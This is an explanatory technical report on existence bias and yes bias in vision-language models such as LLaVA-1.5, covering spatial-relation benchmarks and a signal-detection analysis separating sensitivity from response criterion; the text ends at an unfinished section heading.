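# Existence Bias and Relational Reasoning in Vision-Language Models

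## What existence bias means and how these models read an image

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and some text and answer in text, name the objects in a picture well, but many also accept false statements about where those objects are relative to one another. Existence bias is a proposed explanation for this mistake, in which the model finds the objects and treats their presence as reason enough to answer "yes".

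One picture in *An Existential Crisis*, an undated project report by Karthikeyan, Enkhtuvshin and colleagues, has a pink circle at the top and a green star at the bottom. The report pairs it with two questions, "Is the pink circle above the green star?" and "Is the green star above the pink circle?" The correct answers are "yes" and "no", but a model that only checks whether both objects are present will answer "yes" to both. The report proposes existence bias as the cause of such errors. On any test of such questions where half the correct answers are "no", this model scores exactly 50%, about the same as random guessing. The two strategies differ in their false-positive rate, which is the share of questions answered "yes" among those whose correct answer is "no". That rate is 100% for this model and about 50% for random guessing.

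In "Is the circle above the star?", the circle is the subject and the star is the reference object. Swapping them reverses the correct answer, although the picture and the words in the question stay the same. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) identify at least two computations behind a correct answer: recovering where the objects are and assigning each one its role in the question. A model that only checks whether the objects are present performs neither computation.

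### From patches to an answer in LLaVA-1.5

Karthikeyan and colleagues worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built it by connecting CLIP, an image encoder that learned to match images with captions, to the language model Vicuna through a small two-layer network.

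The encoder cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It computes a vector for each patch, and the connecting network converts that vector into a list of 4,096 numbers, the format Vicuna uses for words. The language model handles this list, called a visual token, much as it handles a word.

A language model reads its input as a sequence, so the grid of patches has to be flattened into one. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ gets position $24r + c$. The patch to its right is one place later, and the patch directly below it is 24 places later, so "above" becomes a distance in the sequence. To compensate, the encoder adds to each patch a learned vector that marks its position. When Liu and colleagues plotted these vectors in two dimensions, the rows and columns of the original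 grid were clearly visible. The model therefore receives information about where each patch is, but this doesn't establish which patches belong to the star or whether the star is above anything.

Vicuna receives one long sequence made up of general instructions, then the 576 visual tokens, then the user's question. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes this order. The sequence passes through 32 layers. Each token has a hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, which every layer updates.

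Part of the update is attention. A token assigns a weight to itself and to each token before it, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes information from those tokens into its own hidden state in proportion to those weights. Each layer has 32 attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. One head might draw mostly on the patches that contain the star, while another draws on the words of the question. An attention map shows how much weight one token places on each image patch at a given layer and head.

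Tokens draw only on what comes before them. The visual tokens precede the question, so their hidden states are the same for both questions about the circle and the star. When Song and colleagues copied image-token states from a run with one question into a run with the roles reversed, this restored almost none of the answers, as expected. The model must therefore distinguish the two questions at the question's own tokens or later. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocks attention between groups of tokens and records how the answer's probability changes. It reports that in LLaVA models, information moves from the image positions to the question positions in the lower and middle layers, and then from the question positions to the last position in the sequence.

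The answer comes from that last position. After layer 32 the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score $z$ for every word in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes/no question two scores matter:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

If the difference is positive, "yes" is the more likely answer. LLaVA-1.5 generates "yes" as it would any other next word, with no separate component for judging truth. Anything that raises the word's score therefore makes it more likely, including the relation being true, the mere presence of a star in the image, and a tendency to agree learned in training.

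A false "yes" can therefore arise in more than one way. If the difference between the scores is about the same for true and false statements, the model has low sensitivity, meaning it can't tell them apart. If the difference is reliably larger for true statements but still above zero for false ones, the model's criterion, the amount of evidence required for a "yes", is too lenient. Accuracy can be 50% in either case, but a stricter threshold would fix only the lenient criterion.

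### Tests that hold the objects fixed

Earlier benchmarks often mixed spatial questions with other difficulties, such as finding the right person in a crowd, so a wrong answer showed little about how well a model understood relations. Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (VSR), tried to isolate the relation. They paired photographs from COCO, a large public collection, so that both showed the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop. An annotator then completed the sentence "The cat is ___ the laptop" with a relation from a fixed list that made it true of one photograph and false of the other. At least three more people checked each example, and it was kept only if two-thirds or more agreed with the label. The final dataset has 10,972 examples and 66 relations.

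The cat and the laptop appear in both photographs, so checking for them doesn't help. Two people labelling a sample of 500 examples averaged 95.4% accuracy. The best models, LXMERT and ViLT, reached 70.1% and 69.3% after training on the dataset. VisualBERT got 55.2% with the same training, and CLIP got 56.0% without training on it, both close to chance.

Some of these errors have explanations that don't involve a bias towards objects. VisualBERT, unlike LXMERT and ViLT, receives no explicit information about where things are in the image, and Liu and colleagues think this explains the performance gap between it and the other two. The labels can also cause errors, because VSR counts "left of" as true if it holds from either the viewer's perspective or the reference object's (a bench has its own left and right). Among 616 true left/right statements, 68 were true only from the object's perspective.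 A model that reads positions correctly from the image will tend to answer "no" to those, whereas existence bias would lead it to wrongly answer "yes" to false statements.

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, took their own photographs for tighter control. Ordinary photographs show mugs on tables and hardly ever under them, so a model can do well by relying on its language prior, meaning what it would answer from the words alone. The researchers used a camera on a tripod to photograph a mug on, under, left of and right of the same table, and did the same with other household objects and a dog. A second group shows pairs of smaller objects on a black tabletop. The benchmark, What'sUp, has 820 photographs in 205 sets of four.

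For each photograph, a model had to pick one of four captions that differed only in the preposition. People scored 100% on a sample. The best of the 18 models, BLIP-VQA, scored 47.8%. Guessing gives 25%, and many of the other models scored within a few points of that.

BLIP-VQA answers in words, so Kamath and colleagues asked it four yes/no questions about each photograph ("Is the mug on the table?", "Is the mug under the table?" and so on) and counted its answer as correct if "yes" was most probable for the question that matched the photograph. Only the ranking counts, so an equal lean towards "yes" on all four questions doesn't affect the score. BLIP-VQA still failed on more than half of the photographs, so such a lean can't fully explain its errors. The arrangement of the objects had too little effect on the probabilities, or the wrong effect.

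What'sUp also allows stricter scoring, which gives credit only if the model is right about both photographs in an opposing pair, such as mug on table and mug under table. A model that always picks the same caption gets 25% of single photographs right and no pairs. On the furniture photographs, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 26.5% on single photographs and 1.0% on pairs. Guessing independently on each photograph would score 6.3% on pairs. BLIP-VQA did better, with 57.8% on single photographs and 44.2% on pairs. Song and colleagues later found that the Vicuna model from LLaVA-1.5, given text descriptions of scenes instead of images, nearly always answered "left" or "above". It therefore scored 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs.

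A model can recognise a mug and a table but miss how they relate. Kamath and colleagues looked for the cause in the training of CLIP-style models, which learn to pick the caption that belongs to a given image from a large batch. Two captions in a batch will almost never differ only in a preposition, so getting the objects right is usually enough. Common spatial prepositions also appeared in only about 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large public training set. When the researchers added each caption's opposite ("under" for "on") to the training batches, CLIP narrowed the choice to the two rival captions but could not consistently learn which was right. In tests with four captions to choose from, four CLIP variants always chose the correct colour for a recoloured object but averaged only 31% on prepositions.

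This is probably the best reason to find existence bias plausible, since the training rewards a model for spotting objects and seldom for relating them. It is indirect evidence about LLaVA-1.5, though, because that model takes its image encoder from CLIP but produces the "yes" with a language model that went through its own further training.

Later models do much better on these tests. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues tested two models of similar size on four-way questions from a subset of What'sUp. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, released in 2025, scored 96.1%. The same Qwen model scored 85.4% on VSR in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026). Existence bias is thus a hypothesis about certain models, and its proponents argued for it specifically in LLaVA-1.5.

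### A behaviour and its proposed cause

Karthikeyan and colleagues distinguish yes bias from existence bias. Yes bias is the tendency to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which shows up as a high false-positive rate. Existence bias is the mechanism they propose for it, in which the model treats the presence of the "relevant entities" in the image as sufficient evidence that the relation in the question holds. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a strong yes bias on their questions. Counting answers is enough to establish yes bias, but establishing existence bias requires showing that the presence of the objects causes the "yes" answers.

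Other things could produce it. The first LLaVA also tended to answer "yes", and Liu and colleagues, who built both that model and LLaVA-1.5, blamed a shortage of yes/no questions in its training data. When they added VQA-v2, a large set of short questions and answers about images, the model's score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, rose from 809.6 to 1197.0. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on that data, so the explanation is less convincing for it, but some of the old habit may well have survived. Such a habit would not depend on whether the picture contained any objects.

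The definition is also ambiguous. "Relevant entities" are presumably the named objects, the circle and the star, but elsewhere in the report Karthikeyan and colleagues write that scenes with "any shapes" make a "yes" more likely, and that the model may take "unrelated shapes" as evidence for the relation. These are different hypotheses. If the named objects have to be there, the model must be matching "pink circle" to a pink circle, so its object recognition is working and the error occurs later. If any objects will do, the model only has to distinguish a picture with objects in it from an empty one.

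For the question "Is the pink circle above the green star?", the simplest versions of these rules give the following answers (counting "no" as correct when an object is missing):

| Scene | Correct answer | Named objects suffice | Any objects suffice | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle above star | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Star above circle | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Star alone | no | no | yes | yes |
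| Blue square and red triangle | no | no | yes | yes |
| Empty background | no | no | no | yes |

The three faulty rules give the same answers whenever both named objects are in the picture, so balanced questions about such scenes cannot distinguish them, however many are used. An empty background distinguishes the constant "yes" from the other two. Distinguishing those two requires a scene that contains objects but is missing at least one of the named ones.

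Real models are unlikely to follow any of these rules strictly. The presence of objects might only raise the score for "yes", by an amount that depends on how many there are. The two readings would still predict different results in crowded scenes. If the pink circle is removed from a picture of four shapes, three are left. If only the named objects count, "yes" should become much less likely, just as it would in a picture of two shapes. If any object counts, the three remaining shapes may be enough to keep the answer at "yes".

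## Balanced yes/no questions: the experiment on LLaVA-1.5

Karthikeyan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B yes/no relation questions that each named two objects, both in the picture, so the answers alone can't distinguish existence bias from always answering "yes". They also asked about the scenes in three other formats, and comparing the results shows that the model had more information about the arrangement than its yes/no accuracy suggests.

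### Scenes and prompts

The pictures contain squares, circles, triangles and stars in nine colours on a plain black or white background. A pink circle is no more likely to be above a green star than below it, so the language prior has little to offer. The shapes sit on the same 24-by-24 grid that the image encoder uses, and the scenes come in five levels:

- **Level 0:** two small shapes, one patch each, in adjacent cells.
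- **Level 1:** two small shapes anywhere in the same row or column.
- **Level 2:** two larger shapes, up to four by four patches, anywhere in the picture.
- **Level 3:** three shapes of the larger kind.
- **Level 4:** four shapes, which may touch or overlap.

Existence questions ask whether an object is in the picture ("Is there a pink circle?"). Yes/no relation questions ask whether two objects stand in a given relation ("Is the green star above the pink circle?"). Direction questions ask where the subject is relative to the reference object and allow two answers, which are "above" and "below" for some questions and "left" and "right" for others. Attribute questions ask for the colour or shape of the object in a given place, such as below the pink circle.

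The experiment used 3,352 yes/no relation questions, 1,676 direction questions and 1,196 attribute questions, spread almost evenly over the four directions. The correct answer was "yes" for exactly half of the yes/no relation questions.

Each type of question had one fixed prompt. The prompt for yes/no relation questions included the instruction "Use the spatial layout in the image" and limited the answer to "yes" or "no", listed in that order. The existence prompt had the same two options but didn't mention the layout. The prompt for direction questions began with the allowed words ("above" or "below", for example), and the prompt for attribute questions began with the nine colours or the four shapes. None of the prompts contained worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. The researchers read the outputs and found that LLaVA reliably answered with one of the listed words.

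### Accuracy in the four formats

The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Format | Chance | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence (yes/no) | 50 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 68.1 | 69.4 | 76.6 |
| Relation (yes/no) | 50 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 50.6 | 51.3 |
| Direction (two options) | 50 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
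| Attribute by location | 18 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 77.7 | 65.7 | 52.1 | 62.7 |

On the yes/no relation questions, the model answered "yes" to about 96.5% of the false statements. With an overall accuracy of 51.3%, this implies that it also accepted about 99% of the true ones. With so many false positives, accuracy can't exceed about 52%, even if the model accepts every true statement. The score is close to that ceiling, so it is a very poor measure of how well the model tells true statements from false ones.

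The background made almost no difference, with 51.7% on black and 50.9% on white. (For existence questions, the report gives 80.0% and 81.2% for the two backgrounds. These can't both be right, since the overall score is lower than either. They match the scores for levels 0 and 1, so this looks like a copying mistake.)

The model scored 76.6% on existence and 51.3% on relations, which Karthikeyan and colleagues read as a sign that it recognises objects but fails to relate them. However, its recognition was not that strong. When asked directly, it gave the right colour 58.5% of the time and the right shape 66.0%. At level 0 it counted the objects correctly in only 2.5% of cases and often answered "1". The researchers suspect that the model can merge two adjacent one-patch shapes into a single object.

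The model also leaned towards "yes" on existence questions, but much less. If half of those questions were about missing objects, an accuracy of 76.6% means the false-positive rate was at most 47%. So LLaVA answers "no" fairly often when the object is missing, but almost never when both objects are present in the wrong places. Existence bias predicts this pattern, but so does a lenient threshold for answering "yes" that gives objects no special role, as long as a missing star lowers the score for "yes" much more than a misplaced one does.

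The model seems to do best on the attribute questions, scoring 62.7% against a chance level of 18% (the average of one in four for shapes and one in nine for colours), but this baseline is too low to test spatial reasoning. When there are only two objects in the picture, the object below the pink circle has to be the other one, so the model can name its colour without working out where anything is. Ruling out the pink circle leaves two candidates when there are three objects, and three when there are four. If the candidates all looked different and the model always named them correctly, picking one at random would score 50% with three objects and 33% with four. The model scored higher, at 65.7% and 52.1%, so it probably did use position to some extent.

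The direction questions offer a cleaner comparison because they cover the same relations and also have a chance level of 50%. The model scored 67.4% on them, 16 points higher than on the yes/no questions. "Yes" is not an available answer to the direction questions, so a tendency to say it can't affect the score. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest that moving away from binary choices improves performance, but a choice between "above" and "below" is also binary.

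A model with no usable information about the arrangement would get 50% in both formats, so LLaVA has some of this information. At least part of its trouble with yes/no questions may come from how it turns that information into an answer. The argument isn't conclusive, because the model might work out the relation when asked for a direction but not when asked for a "yes" or "no".

### A second bias, towards "right" and "above"

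Accuracy on direction questions depended heavily on which answer was correct. It was 82.6% for "right" and 81.3% for "above", but only 60.6% for "left" and 44.7% for "below". When the subject was below the reference object, LLaVA answered "above" more often than not. Both answers were correct equally often on each axis, so LLaVA chose "above" on about 68% of the vertical questions and "right" on about 61% of the horizontal ones.

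Removing "yes" as an answer thus removes one response bias and exposes another. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) notes that accuracy in a forced choice is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the subject favours none of the options beforehand, and LLaVA clearly favoured some.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, found strong preferences for particular direction words in several models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. They rendered scenes with a sphere and either a cube or a dog, asked for the relation with two, three or four options, and repeated each question with the options in every possible order. They then selected 55 cases in which a model was always right with two options but lost at least 80 percentage points of accuracy when they added a third direction word. In 97.7% of the resulting errors,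 the model chose the added word. When they added "quartz", "violin" or "lantern" instead, accuracy dropped by an average of 16.7 points, compared with 97.8 for direction words, and the wrong answer was almost never the added word. Because they tried every order, the word's position in the list can't explain these results.

Option order may affect the results of the study by Karthikeyan and colleagues. Their vertical prompt lists "above" before "below", so it can't separate a preference for the word "above" from a preference for the first option. LLaVA-1.5 is sensitive to order. In a two-option test by Ma and colleagues, it was right in both orders for only 37.2% of the samples, while independent coin flips would give 25%. LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, may also contribute. It tends to answer "left" or "above" when given text descriptions, but this matches LLaVA's preference only on the vertical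 axis.

### Separating sensitivity from criterion

Psychologists measure sensitivity and criterion separately with signal detection theory. It assumes that each statement produces an amount of evidence that varies but is higher on average for true statements. The answer is "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for true and for false statements, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Both follow from the hit rate $H$, the share of true statements that get a "yes", and the false-positive rate $F$:

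$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A $d'$ of 0 means that the system can't tell true from false, and a negative $c$ means that it leans towards "yes". When a system leans towards neither answer, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a $d'$ of 2 to 84%, according to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses these measures to test whether models recognise the same animal in two images.

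Two models can have similar accuracy but opposite criteria. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two language models that scored 65% and 64% on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, often for no good reason. They were about equally good at telling cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't, but the first should have called it more often and the second less often.

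The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for true and false statements. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no answers can't confirm this. If the assumption fails, $d'$ will change with the criterion even when ability stays the same.

### A worked example

This report's author made the following calculation, which is not in the study, from the published percentages under the equal-variance assumption.

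At level 2, with two large shapes in the picture, accuracy was 54.0% and the model correctly rejected 8.8% of the false statements. Since half of the statements are true, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and this rejection rate. That gives

$$H = 2 \times 54.0\% - 8.8\% = 99.2\%, \qquad F = 100\% - 8.8\% = 91.2\%$$

$$d' \approx 2.41 - 1.35 = 1.06, \qquad c \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}(2.41 + 1.35) = -1.88$$

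So the threshold is nearly two standard deviations below neutral. The true and false statements are still about one standard deviation apart, which is modest but considerably larger than one would expect from 54% accuracy.

If LLaVA had this sensitivity and no preference between the options, its expected score on direction questions would depend on how the evidence for "above" relates to the evidence for "below". If both come from a single quantity, such as the vertical distance between the objects, choosing a direction amounts to putting the threshold at the midpoint, and the expected accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, or 70%. If the model instead assesses "above" and "below" separately, with independent noise, and picks whichever has more support, the expected accuracy is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, or 77%. Stanislaw and Todorov give this second conversion for a choice between two items. LLaVA scored 75.0%.

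At this level, then, the gap between 54.0% and 75.0% doesn't require the model to be any worse at relations when the question calls for a "yes" or "no". The same sensitivity with a different threshold would produce both scores. The other levels are less tidy:

| Level | False-positive rate | Implied hit rate | $d'$ | Predicted direction accuracy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 92.6% | 0.17 | 53–55% | 52.5% |
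| 1 | 90.0% | 92.6% | 0.17 | 53–55% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 91.2% | 99.2% | 1.06 | 70–77% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 96.1% | 99.9% | 1.33 | 75–83% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 100.0% | undefined | none | 67.3% |

The level 0 result fits the prediction. The model can barely tell true from false in either format, which makes sense if it often takes the two adjacent shapes for one. Level 1 has the same yes/no figures, but the direction score is 67.5%, well above the prediction. At level 3, the model did worse than predicted.

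Chance may explain part of the difference between the two formats at level 1. The percentages look like fractions of 160 yes/no questions and 80 direction questions (82 out of 160 is 51.25%, and 54 out of 80 is 67.5%). With samples this small, the standard error is roughly 0.3 for $d'$ and about five percentage points for the direction score. The difference may also be real, in which case LLaVA used information about the small, separated shapes to choose a direction but hardly used it to answer "yes" or "no".

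At level 3, the uncertainty in $d'$ comes mainly from the hit rate, because small changes close to 100% produce large changes in $d'$. If the false-positive rate stays at level 2's 91.2%, a hit rate of 98% gives a $d'$ of 0.70, 99% gives 0.97, 99.5% gives 1.22 and 99.9% gives 1.74. A handful of answers can therefore determine whether the model's sensitivity looks weak or fairly good.

Because the published figures for level 3 are rounded, they allow any hit rate from 99.75% to 100%, so $d'$ could be anything from about 1.05 upwards. The bottom of that range predicts a direction score of 70%, not far from the 67.6% that LLaVA got.

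Level 4 gives no usable $d'$ because the implied hit rate is 100%, for which $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov call $d'$ indeterminate when only one of the two rates is at an extreme. A common fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false positives, and 1 to the number of statements of each kind. But here the result would depend mostly on the number of questions. For the same percentages, the corrected $d'$ would be about 0.5 with 100 true and 100 false statements, and about 0.9 with 500 of each.

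The preference for "right" and "above" affects the comparison only slightly. The same formulas suggest that without it, accuracy would have been about 73% instead of 71.6% on horizontal questions and about 65% instead of 63.0% on vertical ones.

A language model also allows a more direct measurement of sensitivity, because the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" is a graded rating of each statement. Comparing these differences shows how often a true statement ranks above a false one, regardless of the model's threshold for answering "yes". This would avoid inferring sensitivity from a hit rate of 99.2%.

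### What a lenient criterion can explain

A very low threshold for answering yes, combined with weak sensitivity, explains the nearly perfect hit rate and the many false positives. It also explains the direction scores at levels 0 and 2. This explanation does not require the presence of objects to have any effect.

A threshold this extreme can arise without any image. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small text-only model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time, for an accuracy of 50%, even when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one about 89% of the time. Moving only the threshold raised accuracy to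 81%.

A low $c$ can have different causes, though. If the presence of a circle and a star raised LLaVA's score for "yes" equally for true and false statements, the calculation would give the same result as for a general tendency to agree.

One trend does favour a role for objects. The false-positive rate rises from 91.2% with two large shapes to 96.1% with three and 98.8% with four. The implied hit rate also rises, so this looks like a shift towards "yes" rather than a loss of sensitivity. The trend fits the version of existence bias in which any object counts, named or not. The evidence is weak, though, because adding shapes also clutters the scene, and at level 4 the shapes can overlap. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the role of objects more directly by removing some from the picture.

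All of these results come from one model, released in 2023 and tested on pictures of coloured shapes, but the tendency to answer "yes" also appears with other images. *HallusionBench* (2023) attributes some of LLaVA-1.5's poor scores to it, and *VaPR* (2025) reports it on NaturalBench, a test built from paired images and questions. Neither result shows how much of LLaVA's trouble with relations in photographs comes from its threshold and how much from low sensitivity.

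Using only one prompt is a more serious limitation, because wording can shift the threshold substantially. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five text-only models. Accuracy closely tracked the threshold, while the models' ranking of valid and invalid conclusions changed far less. With a different prompt, LLaVA's false-positive rate might have been well below 96.5%, even if it interpreted the scenes no more accurately.

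Rewording a question can also help to explain a bias. Dong and colleagues asked language models whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation, and most leaned towards "no". They then reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" became the answer in favour of using it. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the lean was mainly a preference for the word "no". The other 12 still required too much evidence before favouring the tool.

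One could also ask LLaVA, "Is it wrong to say that the circle is above the star?" If the model is biased toward the word "yes", it should answer "yes" again. If it treats the presence of the two objects as evidence that the circle is above the star, it should answer "no", provided it can handle the negation. Karthikeyan and colleagues used only the direct wording.

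## Relation tests across other and newer models

To find out how far the pattern extends beyond LLaVA-1.5, researchers need tests in which agreeing with everything earns no credit.

### Scoring answers in pairs

Such tests pair two questions about the same objects that have opposite answers. The second question can keep the picture and either replace the relation with its opposite ("left" becomes "right") or swap the subject with the reference object. It can also repeat the first question about a new picture in which the objects have swapped positions. Paired scoring, as on What'sUp, gives credit only if both answers are right.

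Suppose a test has 100 pairs of questions, and the correct answers in each pair are one "yes" and one "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the 200 questions right, so its accuracy is 50%. But it gets one question wrong in every pair, so its paired score is 0%.

| Model | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
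| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Usually right, with independent errors | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5 on coloured shapes | about 99% | about 3.5% | 51.3% | at most 3.5% |

The last row follows from the false-positive rate. A model can't get more pairs right than it gets "no" questions right.

Paired scores also fall below accuracy when there is no bias, as the third row shows. Song and colleagues asked ten VLMs questions about left and right or above and below, then swapped either the objects' places or their roles. Five models made no errors on simple drawn scenes, on single questions or pairs. On the What'sUp photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of single questions correctly, but only 78.3% of pairs after a swap of places and 81.0% after a swap of roles. If errors were independent, it would get about 79% of pairs correct,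 so this drop is not a sign of a fixed answer.

A paired score near zero is much more informative, because it means the model gives the same answer to both questions. But it can't distinguish existence bias from an unconditional "yes", since both would produce a score of zero.

### The MATS audit

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) describes MATS, an audit that uses inverted statements. The audit covered two models that generate text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-chat, and two that score how well a caption matches an image, CLIP and SigLIP. The statements and their photographs came from VSR. The text-generating models had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Thube counted how often a model changed its verdict when the relation was inverted, and how often it accepted a separate set of absurd statements, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear".

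| Model | Changes its verdict | 95% interval | Accepts absurd statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.2% | 0.2–6.4% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | 3.1% | 0.9–9.9% | 75% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 57.1% | 44.1–69.4% | 12% |
| SigLIP-Base | 68.2% | 55.6–78.9% | 8% |

A model guessing randomly would change its verdict half the time. LLaVA and Qwen-VL-chat almost never did, so they weren't guessing randomly. A change counts even if both verdicts are wrong, so LLaVA's paired score can't have been above 1.2%. This agrees well with the 3.5% ceiling on coloured shapes, although this test used photographs and the answer was "TRUE" instead of "yes". Thube also tried yes/no prompts, instructions to rely only on the image, and step-by-step reasoning. None of them reliably fixed the problem, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular prompt.

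The figures for absurd statements are harder to interpret because that set mixes false relations with false colours and objects that aren't in the picture. Existence bias wouldn't lead a model to accept a statement about a missing object. Thube notes that the text-generating models often affirmed such statements anyway, which looks more like a general tendency to agree.

CLIP and SigLIP scored far higher, but on a different task. Thube gave them the competing captions and counted the one closer to the image as their choice, so they could not mark both "TRUE". Chance on this task is 50%, which lies inside CLIP's interval, so CLIP may have been guessing. SigLIP's interval only just excludes 50%. The change of task could account for much of the gap. LLaVA scored 16 points higher on coloured shapes when it chose between two directions than when it answered "yes" or "no".

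Question format also matters in NaturalBench, which has both yes/no and A/B questions. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) describes a change to attention that greatly raised paired accuracy on the yes/no questions but brought no comparable gain on the A/B questions. A bias toward answering yes would produce this difference whether or not the questions were about relations.

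### Relation-hallucination benchmarks

Relation hallucination occurs when a model correctly identifies the objects in a picture but describes a relation between them that doesn't hold. R-Bench and MMRel test for it with yes/no questions like "Does the dog chase a disc in the image?" MMRel covers spatial relations, actions and comparisons.

Wu, Wang and Cai (2025), in *ChainMPQ*, ran both benchmarks on several open models. They give accuracy, precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and $F_1$, which combines precision with the hit rate $H$. These are enough to recover the hit rate,

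$$H = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1}$$

and then, with the accuracy, the false-positive rate. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMRel, $P$ is 56.8% and $F_1$ is 66.4%, so $H$ is about 80%. The table adds sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ under the usual equal-variance assumption.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0% | 80% | 62% | 0.52 | −0.58 |
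| MMRel | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.1% | 84% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.55 |
| MMRel | InternVL3.5-8B | 71.4% | 87% | 45% | 1.26 | −0.51 |
| R-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2% | 97% | 55% | 1.74 | −0.99 |
| R-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9% | 88% | 27% | 1.75 | −0.28 |
| R-Bench | InternVL3.5-8B | 82.3% | 88% | 23% | 1.91 | −0.23 |

All three models lean towards "yes" on both benchmarks, but LLaVA's false-positive rate there is 55% to 62%, far below its 96.5% on coloured shapes. How often it accepts false statements therefore depends on the pictures, the relations and probably the prompt.

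The newer models improve in two different ways, which accuracy alone does not distinguish. On R-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL beats LLaVA by almost nine points with practically the same sensitivity, so nearly all of the gain comes from a stricter criterion. On MMRel, the criterion barely changes, and the models get better at telling true relations from false ones.

Spatial relations are LLaVA's weak point on MMRel. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scores 50.3% on spatial questions about real images and 71.1% on questions about actions. On R-Bench's image-level questions, the same model scores about 78% for both. A model may be able to answer many of R-Bench's spatial questions from which things usually go together, without working out where anything is.

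A false "yes" on these benchmarks can mean that the model misjudged the relation, mistook one object for another, or tends to say "yes" in general. Qin and colleagues tested for mistaken objects with 1,500 R-Bench images, asking one question about an object and one about an action in each image. Four models answered more than 90% of the object questions correctly and scored about 15 percentage points lower on the action questions. Mistaken objects can't explain most of that gap. A general tendency to say "yes" can't either, provided that a fair number of the object questions were about missing objects. The models may still have misjudged the relations, or they may say "yes" too readily only when asked about relations.

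*When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on a selection of R-Bench questions. GPT-5.1 scored 80.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.0%. LLaVA-NeXT, a much smaller open model, scored 80.3%, so R-Bench hardly separates strong models from weak ones. On MMRel, GPT-5.1 and Gemini scored about 90%, but Claude scored only 64.0%.

In the same study, DeepSeek-Janus-7B scored exactly 64.66% on R-Bench whether the images were upright, turned clockwise or turned anticlockwise. A model that gave every question the same answer would also get identical scores. If that is what happened, about 65% of the selected questions have the same correct answer, which makes a score of 80% less impressive than it seems.

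On Reefknot, another relation benchmark, all three commercial models also did better on multiple-choice questions than on yes/no questions (88.5% against 76.6% for GPT-5.1). LLaVA showed the same pattern on coloured shapes, but Reefknot's two formats use different questions, so the format may not be the cause.

### Yes/no questions for models from 2026

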